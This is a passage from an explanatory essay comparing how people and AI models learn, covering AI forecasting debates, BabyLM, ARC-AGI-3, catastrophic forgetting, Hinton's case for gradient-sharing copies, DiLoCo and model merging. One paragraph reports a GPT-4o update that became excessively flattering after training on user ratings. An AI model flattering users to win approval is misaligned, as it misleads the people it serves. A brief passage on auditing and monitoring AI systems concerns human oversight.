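That history is a good argument against a known ceiling. But many of the improvements came from better methods and from combining many people's judgements, which is how Narayanan and Kapoor say human ability grows. The history therefore does not show that a machine would outperform people who had the same methods and the machine's help.

Narayanan and Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, debated the value of faster thinking in Bankless' *LIMITLESS* (2025). Kokotajlo imagined a million AI systems, each thinking 50 times faster than a person. Narayanan replied that the extra speed would help little with tasks such as writing, where limited knowledge of the world and disagreement over what counts as good hold people back.

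Kokotajlo agreed that adding more systems in parallel brings "massive diminishing returns". His group estimated that AI research would go about 25 times faster once AI systems were slightly better than the best human researchers. One of its methods treated a company of AIs running at 30 times human speed as a company that works 30 times faster but has only a thirtieth of the computing power for each unit of work. The group asked researchers how much a shortage of computing power would slow them down, and used their answers to reduce the estimate. The estimate is a forecast based on opinions and covers only AI research.

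Even if we treat a person and a tool as a single unit, the person's speed still limits how fast the unit can work. Suppose a project takes ten hours, one of which a person spends reading results and deciding what to do next. Even if AI does the other nine hours' work instantly, the project still takes an hour, so the team can never work more than ten times faster. This is an example of Amdahl's law, described earlier. A system that makes its own decisions doesn't have this limit, though it may still have to wait for experiments or for people.

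Narayanan and Kapoor would rather have people audit AI systems, monitor them and step in when something goes wrong than approve every action. They expect that requiring approval would usually either lead people to approve actions without checking them or make the system lose out to a less safe competitor. Auditing and monitoring remove much of the delay of waiting for a person, but leave the machine to make most of the decisions. The combined ability of people and machines then belongs to the people only as long as their supervision works.

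The two sides later found they agreed on more than they had expected. In November 2025 they published a joint statement in Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. It defines "strong AGI" as AI that can learn, adapt, work independently and coordinate at least as well as the best people, and do virtually everything people can do, but faster and more cheaply. Both sides agreed that AI would broadly remain a normal technology until strong AGI existed, but that it would not be normal if someone built and deployed strong AGI within the next decade.

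Kokotajlo and two colleagues gave median dates of 2030, 2033 and 2035 for strong AGI. Narayanan and Kapoor thought it would take much longer, because AI would have to learn from the real world, which is slow. Much of what organisations know is unwritten, and testing a drug or an economic policy on people takes time. The AI Futures Project replies that they are assuming machines will always need as much experience as they do now. Teenagers learn to drive in a few months, while self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop, so a machine that learned as efficiently as a teenager would need far less real-world experience.

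## How much experience learning takes: people and language models

A teenager needs far less practice to learn to drive than a self-driving car does, but a language model can be trained on much of the public internet in a few months, and no teenager could read that much in that time. The first comparison is about *data efficiency*, which is how little experience a learner needs to reach a given level of skill. The second is about calendar time, which is how long the learner takes to get that experience. A third measure is the most experience a learner can take in before it dies or its training ends.

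People learn more than machines do from the same amount of experience, but machines can get through more experience in less time, as long as someone has recorded the experience they need or can simulate it. In *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations*, Griffiths gives the example of AlphaGo, a program that beat one of the best Go players in history after several human lifetimes of simulated play. A Go program can play itself as fast as its processors allow, but a car that learns on real roads can gather experience only in real time.

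### Fifty million words and ten trillion

Language is a good test because researchers can count the words that children hear and models read. According to *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning* (2026), children hear between 100,000 and a million words a month, and at most about 30 to 40 million by the age of three. Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon (2026), in *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax learning*, put the total at about 50 million by the age of five, when children handle grammar much as adults do.

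Many current large language models train on 1 trillion to 10 trillion words, according to *Specialization, Diversity, and Scaling in Child-Scale Language Models* (2026). That is 20,000 to 200,000 times as many as a five-year-old has heard. Griffiths makes a similar comparison for GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020 and trained on more than 400 billion tokens. Someone speaking 150 words a minute without a break would need over 5,000 years to say 400 billion words, and about 127,000 years to say 10 trillion.

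A machine can get through the same amount of language in much less calendar time than a person. Suppose, as a round figure, that a model takes 90 days to read ten trillion words. It reads about 1.3 million words a second, so it would cover a child's first five years of language in 39 seconds. It can do this because many processors work on different parts of the text at once and pool what they learn.

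Griffiths puts the limit on a person's total experience at significantly less than a million hours. A hundred years contain about 877,000 hours, and people sleep through roughly a third of them. Zheng and Meister's upper bound on what a person could learn in that time is about four gigabytes. At one bit per character and five characters a word, ten trillion words contain 5 × 10¹³ bits, or about six terabytes, which is more than 1,500 times the human bound. Neither figure measures what the learner remembers. A model, for example, does not memorise everything it reads.

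A lack of storage does not seem to limit how much people learn. Zheng and Meister estimate that the brain's synapses could hold up to 50 terabytes, about 10,000 times as much as a person could get from the genome and a lifetime of learning combined. The brain may well store information inefficiently, but by this estimate a lifetime is far too short to fill it.

The four-gigabyte bound leaves out anything people might learn without noticing. One optic nerve can carry up to about 100 million bits per second. If the brain stored even a thousandth of one per cent of that, or 1,000 bits per second, the lifetime total would rise a hundredfold, to nearly 400 gigabytes. The bound is therefore more convincing as a limit on what people can deliberately memorise than on all the ways experience changes a brain.

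Unnoticed learning would also affect the comparison of data efficiency. When a toddler hears the word "cup" while holding one, a count of the words she hears leaves out what she learns from her eyes and hands.

### Training a model on a child's share of words

Since 2023, researchers have run an annual challenge called BabyLM to see how much a model can learn from roughly as many words as a child hears. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) sets out the current rules. Entrants in the "Strict" track may use up to 100 million words, and those in "Strict-Small" up to 10 million. A new track mixes English, Dutch and Chinese. Entrants can choose their own text or use the official collection, which combines conversations with children, children's stories, film subtitles, simple encyclopedia articles and adult dialogue.

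A model may train on its text more than once, up to a total of a billion words in Strict and 100 million in Strict-Small, counting repeats. This usually means ten passes. The organisers introduced this limit in 2025 because entrants with more computing power had done better in 2024 and because children do not hear everything they are told hundreds of times. They do not limit computing power itself, partly because a child's brain may do more computation than any entry. A larger model may act as a teacher, but the words it produces count towards the limit. Entrants may use distillation, which trains one model to imitate another's outputs, only if they also count the words that the other model trained on.

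The main grammar test, BLiMP, consists of 67,000 pairs of sentences. A typical pair might be "The keys are on the table" and "The keys is on the table". A model gets the pair right if it gives the correct sentence a higher probability, so guessing scores 50%. Bazin and colleagues report that the best model, GPT-BERT, scored 81% when trained on 10 million words of text and 86% when trained on 100 million. Individual adults score about 90%, and their pooled answers reach 96%.

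Models do much worse on rarer constructions than that small gap suggests. To turn "The boy who is smiling can swim" into a question, English speakers move "can" to the front: "Can the boy who is smiling swim?" A learner who had picked up the simpler rule of moving the first auxiliary verb would say "Is the boy who smiling can swim?" Small models hardly beat chance on tests of forming questions, and in one set of experiments they did about as badly when trained on 50 million words as on 10 million.

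Progress has also been uneven. In *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge*, Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues (2025) retrained versions of GPT-BERT, the 2024 winner, under the new limit on repetition and compared them with the 2025 entries. New entries scored higher in the 10-million-word track, but none beat the best GPT-BERT scores in the 100-million-word track.

Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) report in *Data-Efficient Language Modeling* that their model led the public Strict-Small leaderboard on 8 September 2026 with 42.25, and that the best entry from anyone else scored 41.80. They say an automated research system developed the model. BabyLM decides its awards separately, and its workshop meets in late October. The overall score averages nine very different measures, so 42.25 does not mean that the model knows 42% of English. Across the ten models that Yang and colleagues compare,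 three of those measures show the weak spots more clearly.

| Test | Range of scores | Score from guessing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Choosing the grammatical sentence (BLiMP) | 67–73% | 50% |
| Saying where objects are after several moves | 17–29% | 20%, if there are five answers as in 2025 |
| Judging everyday physical actions | 36–41% | 37.5% |

These grammar scores are lower than GPT-BERT's 81%, probably in part because that record predates the limit on repetition. The other two rows suggest that a model trained on 10 million words learns a fair amount about the form of English but very little about the world.

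### What children seem to do differently

*Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning* compared vocabulary growth with the amount of language each learner had received. Children got better at learning words over early childhood, but language models did not, even when they trained on speech addressed to children. The paper suggests this as one possible reason children need so much less data. The result also fits Griffiths's argument that a creature with little time benefits from learning how to learn.

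Parents use short sentences, repeat themselves and talk about what is in front of them, which may help children learn from fewer words. But Bazin and colleagues found no consistent benefit from such speech for language models. Models trained on 4.3 million words of conversation with children got the same BLiMP score as models trained on 4.3 million words of Wikipedia. Either both kinds of text are equally informative about grammar, or children use something in speech that these models miss, such as who is talking to them.

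Researchers have also trained models on what individual children heard. *Baby Scale* (2026) used transcripts of videos from children aged 6 to 36 months. With more data, the models improved acceptably on grammar, but they gained less knowledge of meaning and the world than models trained on artificial text did. Results also varied substantially from child to child. *Specialization, Diversity, and Scaling in Child-Scale Language Models* kept the total at 100,000 words and found that mixing speech from more children helped a model predict new speech but had no clear effect on grammar.

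The evidence is mixed on whether models learn words in the same order as children. *Baby Scale* found that the probabilities its models gave to individual words correlated with children's learning of those words. *Relational Attention for Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026) describes a model that ranked near the top of the Strict leaderboard even though its order of learning showed no reliable relation to children's.

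Adding pictures and conversation to training has not closed the gap so far. Choshen and colleagues report that no entry trained on images with text beat the organisers' own models, and no entry that learned from a teacher model beat those in the Strict track. These are weak tests of how much seeing and being with other people help a child learn. The image track attracted few entries, and entrants had to use image data that the organisers had already processed, which may have held their models back.

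Charpentier and colleagues also found that some models limited to 100 million words of training text did about as well on BLiMP, a grammar test, as a Llama model with 70 billion weights that was trained on trillions more words. They scored well below the Llama model on broader tests of understanding. Most of the extra data therefore does not seem to be needed for basic grammar.

Unlike BabyLM models, large models also gain the ability to pick up a new task from a few examples in a prompt. Charpentier and colleagues cite research in which the internal mechanism for this appeared only after a model had been trained on 2.5 to 5 billion tokens. Models may therefore need a huge amount of slow learning before they can learn quickly.

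### Did evolution do some of the learning in advance?

Griffiths suggests that evolution similarly gives each person the equivalent of "pre-training", the long first stage in which a language model learns from general text. Baby gazelles, for example, run shortly after birth, so they can't be learning to run from scratch. On this view, a language model has to learn in one stage what people get partly from evolution and partly from childhood, and the 50 million words a child hears are only the last part of a much longer learning process.

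The linguist Noam Chomsky argued that children must be born with constraints that rule out most possible grammars. His reason was that the sentences a child hears are consistent with infinitely many grammars, yet children reliably arrive at the right one. BabyLM models have no built-in constraints specific to language, so a model that matched children on the same amount of speech would show that such constraints are unnecessary. Bazin and colleagues point out that no model has done this, so claims to have refuted Chomsky with language models go too far. The models' failures don't prove him right either, because a different design might succeed.

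The genome limits how much evolution can have taught us. It has about three billion bases, and each is one of four chemical letters, which takes two bits to specify:

3 × 10⁹ bases × 2 bits/base = 6 × 10⁹ bits ≈ 0.8 gigabytes

Zheng and Meister call this a vast overestimate of what the genome contributes to the brain, because only a small fraction of the bases encode genes and not all genes are active in the brain. The weights of the largest current models take up terabytes, over a thousand times as much as the whole genome, so nobody can inherit anything like a trained model's store of facts and vocabulary.

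But a short description can be enough to specify a good learner. Zheng and Meister note that the human retina contains many millions of neurons of only about 100 types. Genes specify connections by type, so changing one gene can alter the wiring in thousands of places. Similarly, the program that trains a language model is tiny compared with the weights it produces. Evolution could have supplied a learning method, some expectations about the world and a tendency to pay attention to faces and voices without storing much information.

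The genome can also hold much more information than the language a child hears. At one bit per character, 50 million words of five characters contain 2.5 × 10⁸ bits, or about 30 megabytes, which is 4% of the genome's upper limit. The genome is therefore too small to hold inherited knowledge on the scale of a large model's weights, but large enough for a head start worth as much as all the language a child hears by the age of five. We can't tell from its size whether people have such a head start.

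If pre-training does for a model some of what evolution and childhood do for a person, comparing a newborn with an untrained network puts the network at a slight disadvantage. It is also useful to compare how quickly an adult and a trained model learn something new to both.

### Learning an unfamiliar game

ARC-AGI-3, a test that the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, allows roughly this comparison. It puts the solver in a game-like environment without explaining the rules, so the solver has to try actions, see what they do, work out the goal and reach it. The foundation reports that people solve 100% of the environments, though this does not mean that every person solves every one.

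The best models scored almost nothing at first. The foundation's paper, *ARC-AGI-3*, originally reported a top score of 0.37%, for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. A revision in April raised the top score to 0.50%, for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The later scores come from the foundation's reports *Claude Opus 5* (July 2026) and *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026).

| Date in 2026 | Model | Score |
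| --- | --- | --- |
| March release, as revised in April | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% |
| 3 September | GPT-6 Astra, standard set-up | 62.7% |
| 3 September | GPT-6 Astra, set-up with OpenAI's own features | 99.9% |

GPT-6 Astra has two scores because the foundation tested it with two "harnesses", the software that shows the model the state of the game and passes its chosen actions back. A model's weights do not change as it plays, so whatever it learns about the game has to come from the record it is given, called its context. That record grows with every move, but the model can use only a limited amount of text at a time, so there has to be a way to choose what to keep, shorten or drop.

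The standard harness does not depend on which company made the model. The other harness, the Provider Adapter, uses features that OpenAI designed to manage context. The foundation uses the 62.7% score to compare the model with others. The 37-point difference suggests that the model could work out most of the games but often needed better help to retain what it had found. It does not show progress over time, since both scores date from the same day.

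The score from the standard harness is fairer for comparing models, because each gets the same help. But for testing whether any machine can learn these games as people do, there is no obvious reason to deny it the memory tools its makers built, since people use their own memories. OpenAI says that GPT-6 Astra "saturates" the test. The foundation does not claim that this makes the model an artificial general intelligence.

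These scores are strong evidence that trained models can now learn some unfamiliar tasks from a modest amount of experience, but they don't show that models have caught up with people in overall data efficiency. A 20-year-old player has lived for about 175,000 hours, while a model may have read trillions of words. Newer models may also have practised on similar games, because the foundation released a public preview with playable games in July 2025. Keeping the test environments private stops a model from memorising them but can't prevent it from practising on similar ones.

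### Why new training can erase old skills

A person who learns a game on Monday still knows something about it on Tuesday, but a model that relies on its context starts again in each new session unless someone saves a record of the earlier ones. Developers have to change the model's weights to make a lesson permanent, and this can cause *catastrophic forgetting*, the loss of old skills when a network learns new ones.

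A network with only two weights shows how this happens. Suppose it multiplies two inputs by its weights and adds the results:

output = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂

The old task is to output 2 when both inputs are 1, and the network does this with both weights set to 1. The new task is to output 3 when the inputs are 1 and 0. Training follows the *gradient*, the list of small weight changes that would most reduce the error on the given data. The second input is 0 in the new task, so changing w₂ has no effect, and training only raises w₁ from 1 to 3. The network now gets the new task right, but on the old one it outputs 3 + 1 = 4 instead of 2.

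The network could have done both tasks, because weights of 3 and −1 give the right answers to both. Training didn't find those weights because the new examples contained no information about the old task. If the trainer had mixed in old examples, the gradient would have led to weights that worked for both.

A language model has billions of weights, and many of its skills use the same ones. Musslick and Cohen describe how this kind of sharing makes learning faster but lets tasks interfere with each other. As a result, a model can lose an old skill when it learns a new one. People forget things too, but learning to drive does not usually make them forget how to ride a bicycle.

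Mixing in old examples works only if the developer still has suitable ones, and it uses training time on things the model already knows. Another approach is to penalise unwanted changes. Yang and colleagues continued training their BabyLM model with more of the nearby clues hidden, so it had to use information from earlier in the text. At the same time, they trained it to keep its previous predictions on ordinary inputs. Both runs did better than ordinary further training, though the overall score rose only from 42.02 to 42.25.

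Their smaller experiments also show that forgetting can be hard to detect. After further training, a model could recover its performance on familiar items but still fail to apply the same skill to new ones, so a developer who tested only the familiar items would wrongly conclude that the skill had survived.

In 2026, released models still mostly use written notes to carry lessons from one session to the next. Notes are a poor way to pass on a skill, as Patel's comparison with saxophone students illustrates. A model that keeps making the same mistake at work can leave itself a reminder, but its weights stay the same until its developer trains it again. Further training could store the skill in the weights, at the risk of damaging other skills, and in August Patel still described continual learning as a future development.

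## Copies of one model that learn in parallel

When a developer trains a model further, many copies of it can share the work. Each copy reads different text and calculates how its weights should change. Every copy then applies the average of these changes, so each benefits from text it never read.

Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, thinks this gives machines an enormous advantage over people. The University of Toronto's *U of T’s Geoffrey Hinton delivers Nobel lecture alongside co-laureate* reports that this advantage played a big part in his alarm about the pace of AI. He said digital intelligence is probably "just a better form of intelligence" than ours, because machines are so much better at sharing.

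### Knowledge that dies with its hardware

Hinton set out the argument in a Cambridge lecture, "Two Paths to Intelligence", which the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's *Geoff Hinton Public Lecture* (2023) summarises. Digital computers keep software separate from hardware. Manufacturers build chips precisely enough that the same weights produce the same model on any of them, so if one chip burns out, another can load the weights and keep running the model. In *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?*, Hinton calls such a model immortal.

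A brain's knowledge can't be separated from its hardware, since one person's synapse strengths would not match another's wiring. Hinton calls this *mortal computation*, because the knowledge dies with the hardware.

Machines can also do mortal computation. An analogue chip could store each weight as the conductance of a tiny component, which is how easily current flows through it. The current equals the voltage times the conductance, so the chip multiplies two numbers without the many switching operations of a digital circuit, which could save a great deal of energy. But no two components are exactly alike, and a network that learned on one chip would come to rely on the exact properties of that chip's components. Its weights would not work properly on another chip, so what it had learned would be lost if its chip failed, as happens when a brain dies.

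Such a chip would also need a different way to learn. Developers normally calculate gradients by backpropagation, which works backwards from the network's error to find how much each weight contributed to it. This requires an accurate description of how every part of the network responds, which nobody has for a chip whose parts have their own quirks. Hinton has worked on learning procedures that don't need this description, but he says that none found so far for analogue hardware scales nearly as well as backpropagation.

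The knowledge in a mortal machine can still outlast it if a younger machine learns to imitate its outputs. Hinton compares this process, known as distillation, to education, which he calls "slow and painful". A pupil sees what the teacher says and does but not the connections in the teacher's brain that produced it.

Some readers doubt that analogue chips would be so hard to copy. In *Hinton*, the gears to ascension (2023), a pseudonymous writer on the forum LessWrong, agrees that an exact copy of such a chip would not behave exactly like the original. But the writer suggests scanning the chip, building an approximate replica and correcting it by distillation, which could work better than distillation alone. Nobody in the discussion offered an experiment to test this.

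### One learner spread over many machines

In a podcast interview transcribed in CEOInterviews' *Geoffrey Hinton on digital AI advantage*, Hinton describes how digital copies of a model share what they learn. Each copy calculates how to change its weights to absorb the data it has seen. The copies then exchange these proposed changes, and all of them apply the average.

Suppose there are *n* copies with identical weights *w*, and each reads its own batch of examples. Copy *i* calculates a gradient *g*ᵢ from its batch, and every copy then makes the same update:

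w ← w − η (1/n) Σ gᵢ

Here η is the learning rate, a small number that sets how far the weights move. The gradient points in the direction in which the error rises fastest, so the minus sign makes the weights move the opposite way. The copies start with the same weights and make the same change, so they remain identical and can repeat the process.

A model with a single weight shows what this achieves. It multiplies its input by *w*, which starts at 0. Copy A sees an input of 1 for which the right output is 2. Copy B sees an input of 2 for which the right output is 12. If the error is half the square of the difference between the model's output and the right one, the gradient for an input *x* and a right output *y* is (wx − y)x. The calculation for a learning rate of 0.1 is:

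- Copy A: (0 − 2) × 1 = −2
- Copy B: (0 − 12) × 2 = −24
- Average: −13
- New weight for both copies: 0 − 0.1 × (−13) = 1.3

A single learner that saw both examples would use the gradient of their average error. That gradient equals the average of the two separate gradients, so the learner would also get −13 and move its weight to 1.3. The same holds for any number of copies and weights if the batches are the same size, apart from tiny rounding differences.

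Copies that share gradients learn exactly what one learner would have learned from all the data, only sooner. This is how a model can get through trillions of words in a few months, and Hinton says it is why chatbots can learn "thousands of times more than any one person." The copies don't learn more from each example, so sharing gradients doesn't reduce the number of words a model needs.

His description of agents that share what they have learned also makes the copies sound more independent than they are. In the standard method, no copy changes its weights by itself before it shares, so the copies behave like one learner running on many machines.

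Developers already train large models this way, using a method usually called "data-parallel" training. *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (2025) describes the large-batch form of it as still the default approach.

### How much knowledge is in a trillion bits?

Hinton estimated the size of the advantage in an interview with Tom Mitchell for the podcast series *Machine Learning*. He said that a sentence carries perhaps 100 bits and that people share about ten bits per second if they are lucky. Copies of a model with a trillion weights share around a trillion bits each time they exchange gradients. He concluded that the copies are "billions of times" better than people at sharing.

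A trillion divided by a hundred is ten billion, so the figure follows if one exchange of gradients is equivalent to one sentence. But Hinton's estimates vary. The summary of his June 2025 lecture on the University of Bristol's *Richard Gregory Memorial Lecture* page gives the figure as "millions of times", which is a thousand times smaller.

His trillion bits allows one bit for each weight, and developers commonly use 16. Copying all the weights of such a model over a fast link of 400 gigabits per second takes:

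10¹² weights × 16 bits = 1.6 × 10¹³ bits

1.6 × 10¹³ bits / (4 × 10¹¹ bits/s) = 40 s

The number of bits in a file is a poor measure of how much knowledge it contains. A network with random weights takes up as much space as a trained one and also takes 40 seconds to copy, but it can't do anything useful. So it is misleading to compare those 40 seconds with the roughly 50,000 years a person would need to pass on the same number of bits at ten bits per second.

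The same problem affects exchanges of gradients. All the copies start with the same weights, so a gradient can't give them more information than the data it was computed from. Suppose a copy reads 10,000 tokens before each exchange. At four characters per token and one bit per character, the text contains about 40,000 bits that the copy could not have predicted. The gradient takes up 1.6 × 10¹³ bits, 400 million times as many.

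Copies send each other gradients, even though sending the text itself would be far quicker, because a copy that receives the gradient can learn from the text without having to process it. People have no equivalent, so someone who is given a book still has to read it to learn from it.

For a fairer comparison, suppose that 1,000 copies each read 10,000 tokens. Together they read text containing 40 million bits, and one 40-second exchange gives every copy the combined effect. A person taking in ten bits per second would need about 46 days nonstop to take in that much. That is 100,000 times longer, far less than a factor of billions. Even this overstates the machines' advantage, since one small change to the weights retains only a fraction of what the text contained. The result depends heavily on the assumed number of copies, because each added copy reads more text without making the averaged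 gradient any larger.

### Why adding copies helps less and less

A gradient from a small batch is a rough estimate of the gradient from all the training data, much as a poll of ten people is a rough guide to an election. Averaging over more examples makes the estimate more accurate, but quadrupling the number of examples only halves the random error. Eventually the estimate is accurate enough that further copies add little new information.

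Even a perfect gradient gives the best direction only from the current weights. After a small step the best direction is usually different, so the copies have to calculate it again. Because each step depends on the result of the last, training has a serial limit too, which adding copies can't remove.

Sam McCandlish, Jared Kaplan, Dario Amodei and colleagues measured this limit in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training* (2018). They found that the number of steps needed to reach a given level of performance roughly follows:

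S = S_min (1 + B_crit/B)

*B* is the number of examples, or tokens, in each combined batch. S_min is the number of steps training would need with perfect gradients. B_crit is the *critical batch size*, at which training takes twice S_min steps.

Suppose, in round numbers, that S_min is 10,000 steps, the critical batch size is a million tokens, and each copy reads 250,000 tokens per step.

| Copies | Tokens per step | Steps | Total tokens read |
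| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 250,000 | 50,000 | 12.5 billion |
| 4 | 1 million | 20,000 | 20 billion |
| 16 | 4 million | 12,500 | 50 billion |
| 400 | 100 million | 10,100 | about 1 trillion |

Four copies finish 2.5 times as fast as one, which is a good speedup. Four hundred copies finish only about five times as fast, and in total they read 81 times as much text as one copy to reach the same level.

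McCandlish and colleagues found that the critical batch size grows during training, because the easy improvements come first and the later ones are harder to distinguish from noise. It was also larger for more complex tasks. In *How Does Critical Batch Size Scale in Pre-training?* (2024), Hanlin Zhang and colleagues found that the critical batch size for language models depends mainly on the amount of training data and much less on the size of the model. Developers who train on more text can therefore use more copies efficiently.

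### Copies that exchange less often

Averaging after every step requires fast communication between the copies. If exchanging a trillion weights took 40 seconds each time, communication alone would take 46 days over 100,000 steps. Developers avoid this delay by putting thousands of chips in one data centre and connecting them with many fast links. The need for such links has made distant data centres hard to combine.

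The copies must also wait for the slowest one. If each of 1,000 copies has a one-in-a-thousand chance of stalling during a step, at least one stalls in 63% of steps, and the rest sit idle until it recovers.

In *DiLoCo* ("distributed low-communication"), Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023) let the copies work alone for much longer. Every copy starts with the same weights, takes hundreds of ordinary training steps on its own data, and then shares the difference between its new weights and its starting weights. The method averages these differences and treats the result as one large step, adding some of the momentum from earlier rounds. All the copies then adopt the new weights and repeat the process.

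In the researchers' tests on a standard collection of web text, DiLoCo with eight workers performed as well as fully synchronised training while communicating 500 times less. In the example above, that would cut 46 days of communication to a little over two hours. Training also continued when some workers dropped out, and could use new ones that became available partway through.

DiLoCo is much closer than standard training to Hinton's picture of agents that learn separately and then share, but it doesn't guarantee that the copies will learn exactly what one learner would have learned. In the one-weight example, the best weight is 2 for copy A's data and 6 for copy B's. The best weight for both together is 5.2, because B's error grows faster than A's as the weight moves away from each copy's best value. Copies that average after every step settle at 5.2. If they instead take ten steps alone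 between plain averages, they settle at about 4.4, and their combined error is 24% higher. If each trains alone until its error stops falling, the average is 4 and the combined error is 56% higher.

Real networks can lose much less, because they have many weights to fit what both copies have learned, and the copies are usually trained on similar kinds of text. Douillard and colleagues found that DiLoCo still worked well when the workers had different kinds of data.

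In 2024 Prime Intellect, a company that develops distributed training, used the method to train a larger model, with 10 billion weights, on computers spread over three continents. In early 2025 Douillard and colleagues introduced Streaming DiLoCo, in which copies exchange part of their weights at a time and keep training while the data travel. They reported similar quality to the original method with about a hundredth of the bandwidth.

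*Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* examines how DiLoCo's performance changes with model size. Formulas fitted to smaller training runs forecast that DiLoCo would often produce models that predict new text better than data-parallel training would with the same number of tokens. Tests on models with 4 billion and 10 billion weights confirmed this, even though DiLoCo communicated over 100 times less. One drawback is that developers must tune extra settings for the step that combines the copies' work, and can't infer them from experience with ordinary training.

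Ten billion weights is only a hundredth of the trillion in Hinton's example. These tests also used planned training runs on text that the researchers collected beforehand. Copies that learned from their own work would have much more varied experience, and often no clear measure of whether they had done well.

### Do copies learn from their users?

Hinton told Mitchell that sharing will matter even more once AI agents act in the real world, where each agent gains experience only in real time. Running copies in parallel is then the only way to gain experience faster. If a thousand copies each assisted with one operation a day, together they would see as many operations in a day as a surgeon who performs one daily sees in almost three years. But if a complication takes a year to appear, all thousand copies have to wait a year to learn about it.

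He has also compared digital copies to 10,000 people among whom "whenever one person learned something, everybody else automatically knew it". *인공지능 복제본은 정말 즉시 배우고 공유하는가* ("Do AI copies really learn and share instantly?"), an opinion article in the Korean outlet OhmyNews, objects that this misleads the public about current products. As it points out, most released models keep the same weights until a new version comes out, so if a user corrects one copy's mistake, the others usually go on making it.

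Some of the article's other objections are weaker. One is that one server's data might call for a higher weight and another's for a lower one. Averaging already handles such conflicts, which also arise when a single learner reads two texts that disagree. Another is that copies on different hardware may not compute exactly the same numbers. This is true, since the order in which a chip adds numbers can affect rounding, but developers can correct any drift by sending every copy the same weights from time to time.

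Experience from deployment does sometimes reach the weights. Google's phone keyboard is the clearest example of the process Hinton describes. In *Federated Learning for Mobile Keyboard Prediction* (2018), Andrew Hard and colleagues describe how phones used what their owners typed to train a model that predicts the next word. The phones sent back weight changes instead of the text, and a server averaged them. About 1.5 million phones contributed over four to five days, each only while charging and idle. The model had 1.4 million weights, few enough for a phone to train it and send the changes easily.

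A faster example comes from the code editor Cursor, whose makers reported in September 2025 that they were training its autocomplete model on whether users accepted the model's suggestions. Releasing a new version and collecting enough data for the next training step took them one and a half to two hours. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted its suggestions 28% more often. A central trainer updates the shared model from users' reactions, so the copies don't calculate their own updates, but one user's reactions can still affect another user's suggestions the same day.

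Autocomplete suits this kind of learning because users accept or ignore a suggestion within seconds. Most work doesn't give a signal this clear. A gradient shows how to reduce an error, so the developer needs a way to score the result. A client may not discover that a contract was badly drafted until years later, and a user who thanks a chatbot for its medical advice may not know that the advice was wrong.

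Models can also learn the wrong behavior from feedback that is easy to collect. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, after training it partly on a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The model became excessively flattering, and OpenAI began to withdraw the update within days. The company said that the ratings had weakened the influence of the main reward, which had limited flattery.

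That episode also illustrates why developers don't pool everything continuously. Unlike one employee's mistake, a bad change to shared weights reaches every user at once, so developers test each new version before they release it. Hourly changes to a general-purpose model would leave little time for testing. Developers would also have to prevent each update from erasing old skills, stop hostile users from deliberately teaching the model bad habits, and keep one customer's secrets out of its answers to another. These problems don't rule out continuous pooling in principle, but they make it much harder than averaging gradients from text that the developer chose in advance.

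### What copying costs in energy

According to Hinton, digital computing uses a lot of energy and needs precisely made chips, but in return it lets many machines run the same model.

A human brain uses about 20 watts, so it consumes roughly 3,500 kilowatt-hours in its first 20 years. If training a large model takes 100 megawatts for 90 days (assumed round figures), it uses 216 million kilowatt-hours, about 62,000 times as much. But every person has to learn separately, while a developer can train a model once and copy it. Divided among a million copies, the training energy is 216 kilowatt-hours per copy, about a sixteenth of what the brain used.

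A commenter called nicky, replying to a user called the gears to ascension, argued on similar grounds that mortal hardware would have few uses unless it cost several orders of magnitude less than digital hardware. Otherwise, nicky argued, being able to copy a trained model would be worth more than the energy saved.

This is a strong argument about the efficiency of learning, but copying doesn't reduce the energy a model needs to run. A modern AI chip draws around a kilowatt, as much as 50 brains, and a model with a trillion weights needs several such chips, although they can serve many users at once. Analogue hardware could be more efficient for a device that runs constantly and needs only a narrow skill, if a digital model could teach each chip quickly enough. Digital hardware's extra energy use is easier to justify for knowledge that millions of copies will use and developers want to keep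 updating, because digital models can share what they learn by copying weights, which brains can't do.

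## Combining models that were trained separately

Copies that share gradients stay identical, and copies trained with DiLoCo return to a common set of weights every few hundred steps. Patel's imagined firm has a harder problem, because its copies might work apart for months, one learning tax law and another surgery, before the firm tries to combine them into one model with both skills.

The simplest way to combine separately trained models is to average their weights. This often works if the models started as copies of the same trained model, but it usually fails if each learned from scratch, even if they have the same design and learned the same task.

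### The same knowledge in a different order

A tiny network with two units can show why. Its task is to remove the sign from a number, so that 3 and −3 both produce 3. Each unit multiplies the input by its own weight and passes on the result if it is positive, or 0 if it isn't. The network then adds the two units' outputs.

| | Weight of unit 1 | Weight of unit 2 | Output for 3 | Output for −3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
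| Network A | 1 | −1 | 3 | 3 |
| Network B | −1 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Average of A and B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average after swapping B's units | 1 | −1 | 3 | 3 |

In network A, the first unit handles positive numbers and the second handles negative ones. In network B, the roles are swapped. Both networks are perfect, but averaging their weights produces a network that always outputs 0. The order of the units depends on the random starting weights, so two networks that start from different weights are very unlikely to have the same order.

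Reordering B's units before averaging solves the problem, but larger networks have too many possible orders to try them all. In *Git Re-Basin*, Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa (2022) calculate that a network with three layers of 512 units has about 10³⁴⁹⁸ equivalent orders, compared with around 10⁸² atoms in the observable universe.

Ainsworth and colleagues therefore looked for ways to find a good match without trying every order. Their fastest method compares weights, assuming that units with similar weights do similar jobs. It pairs units one layer at a time and repeats until the match stops improving, which takes a few seconds to a few minutes. A second method pairs units that respond similarly to the same examples. A third uses training to search for an order that makes the averaged model work well. This third method gave the best results but needed far more computing power.

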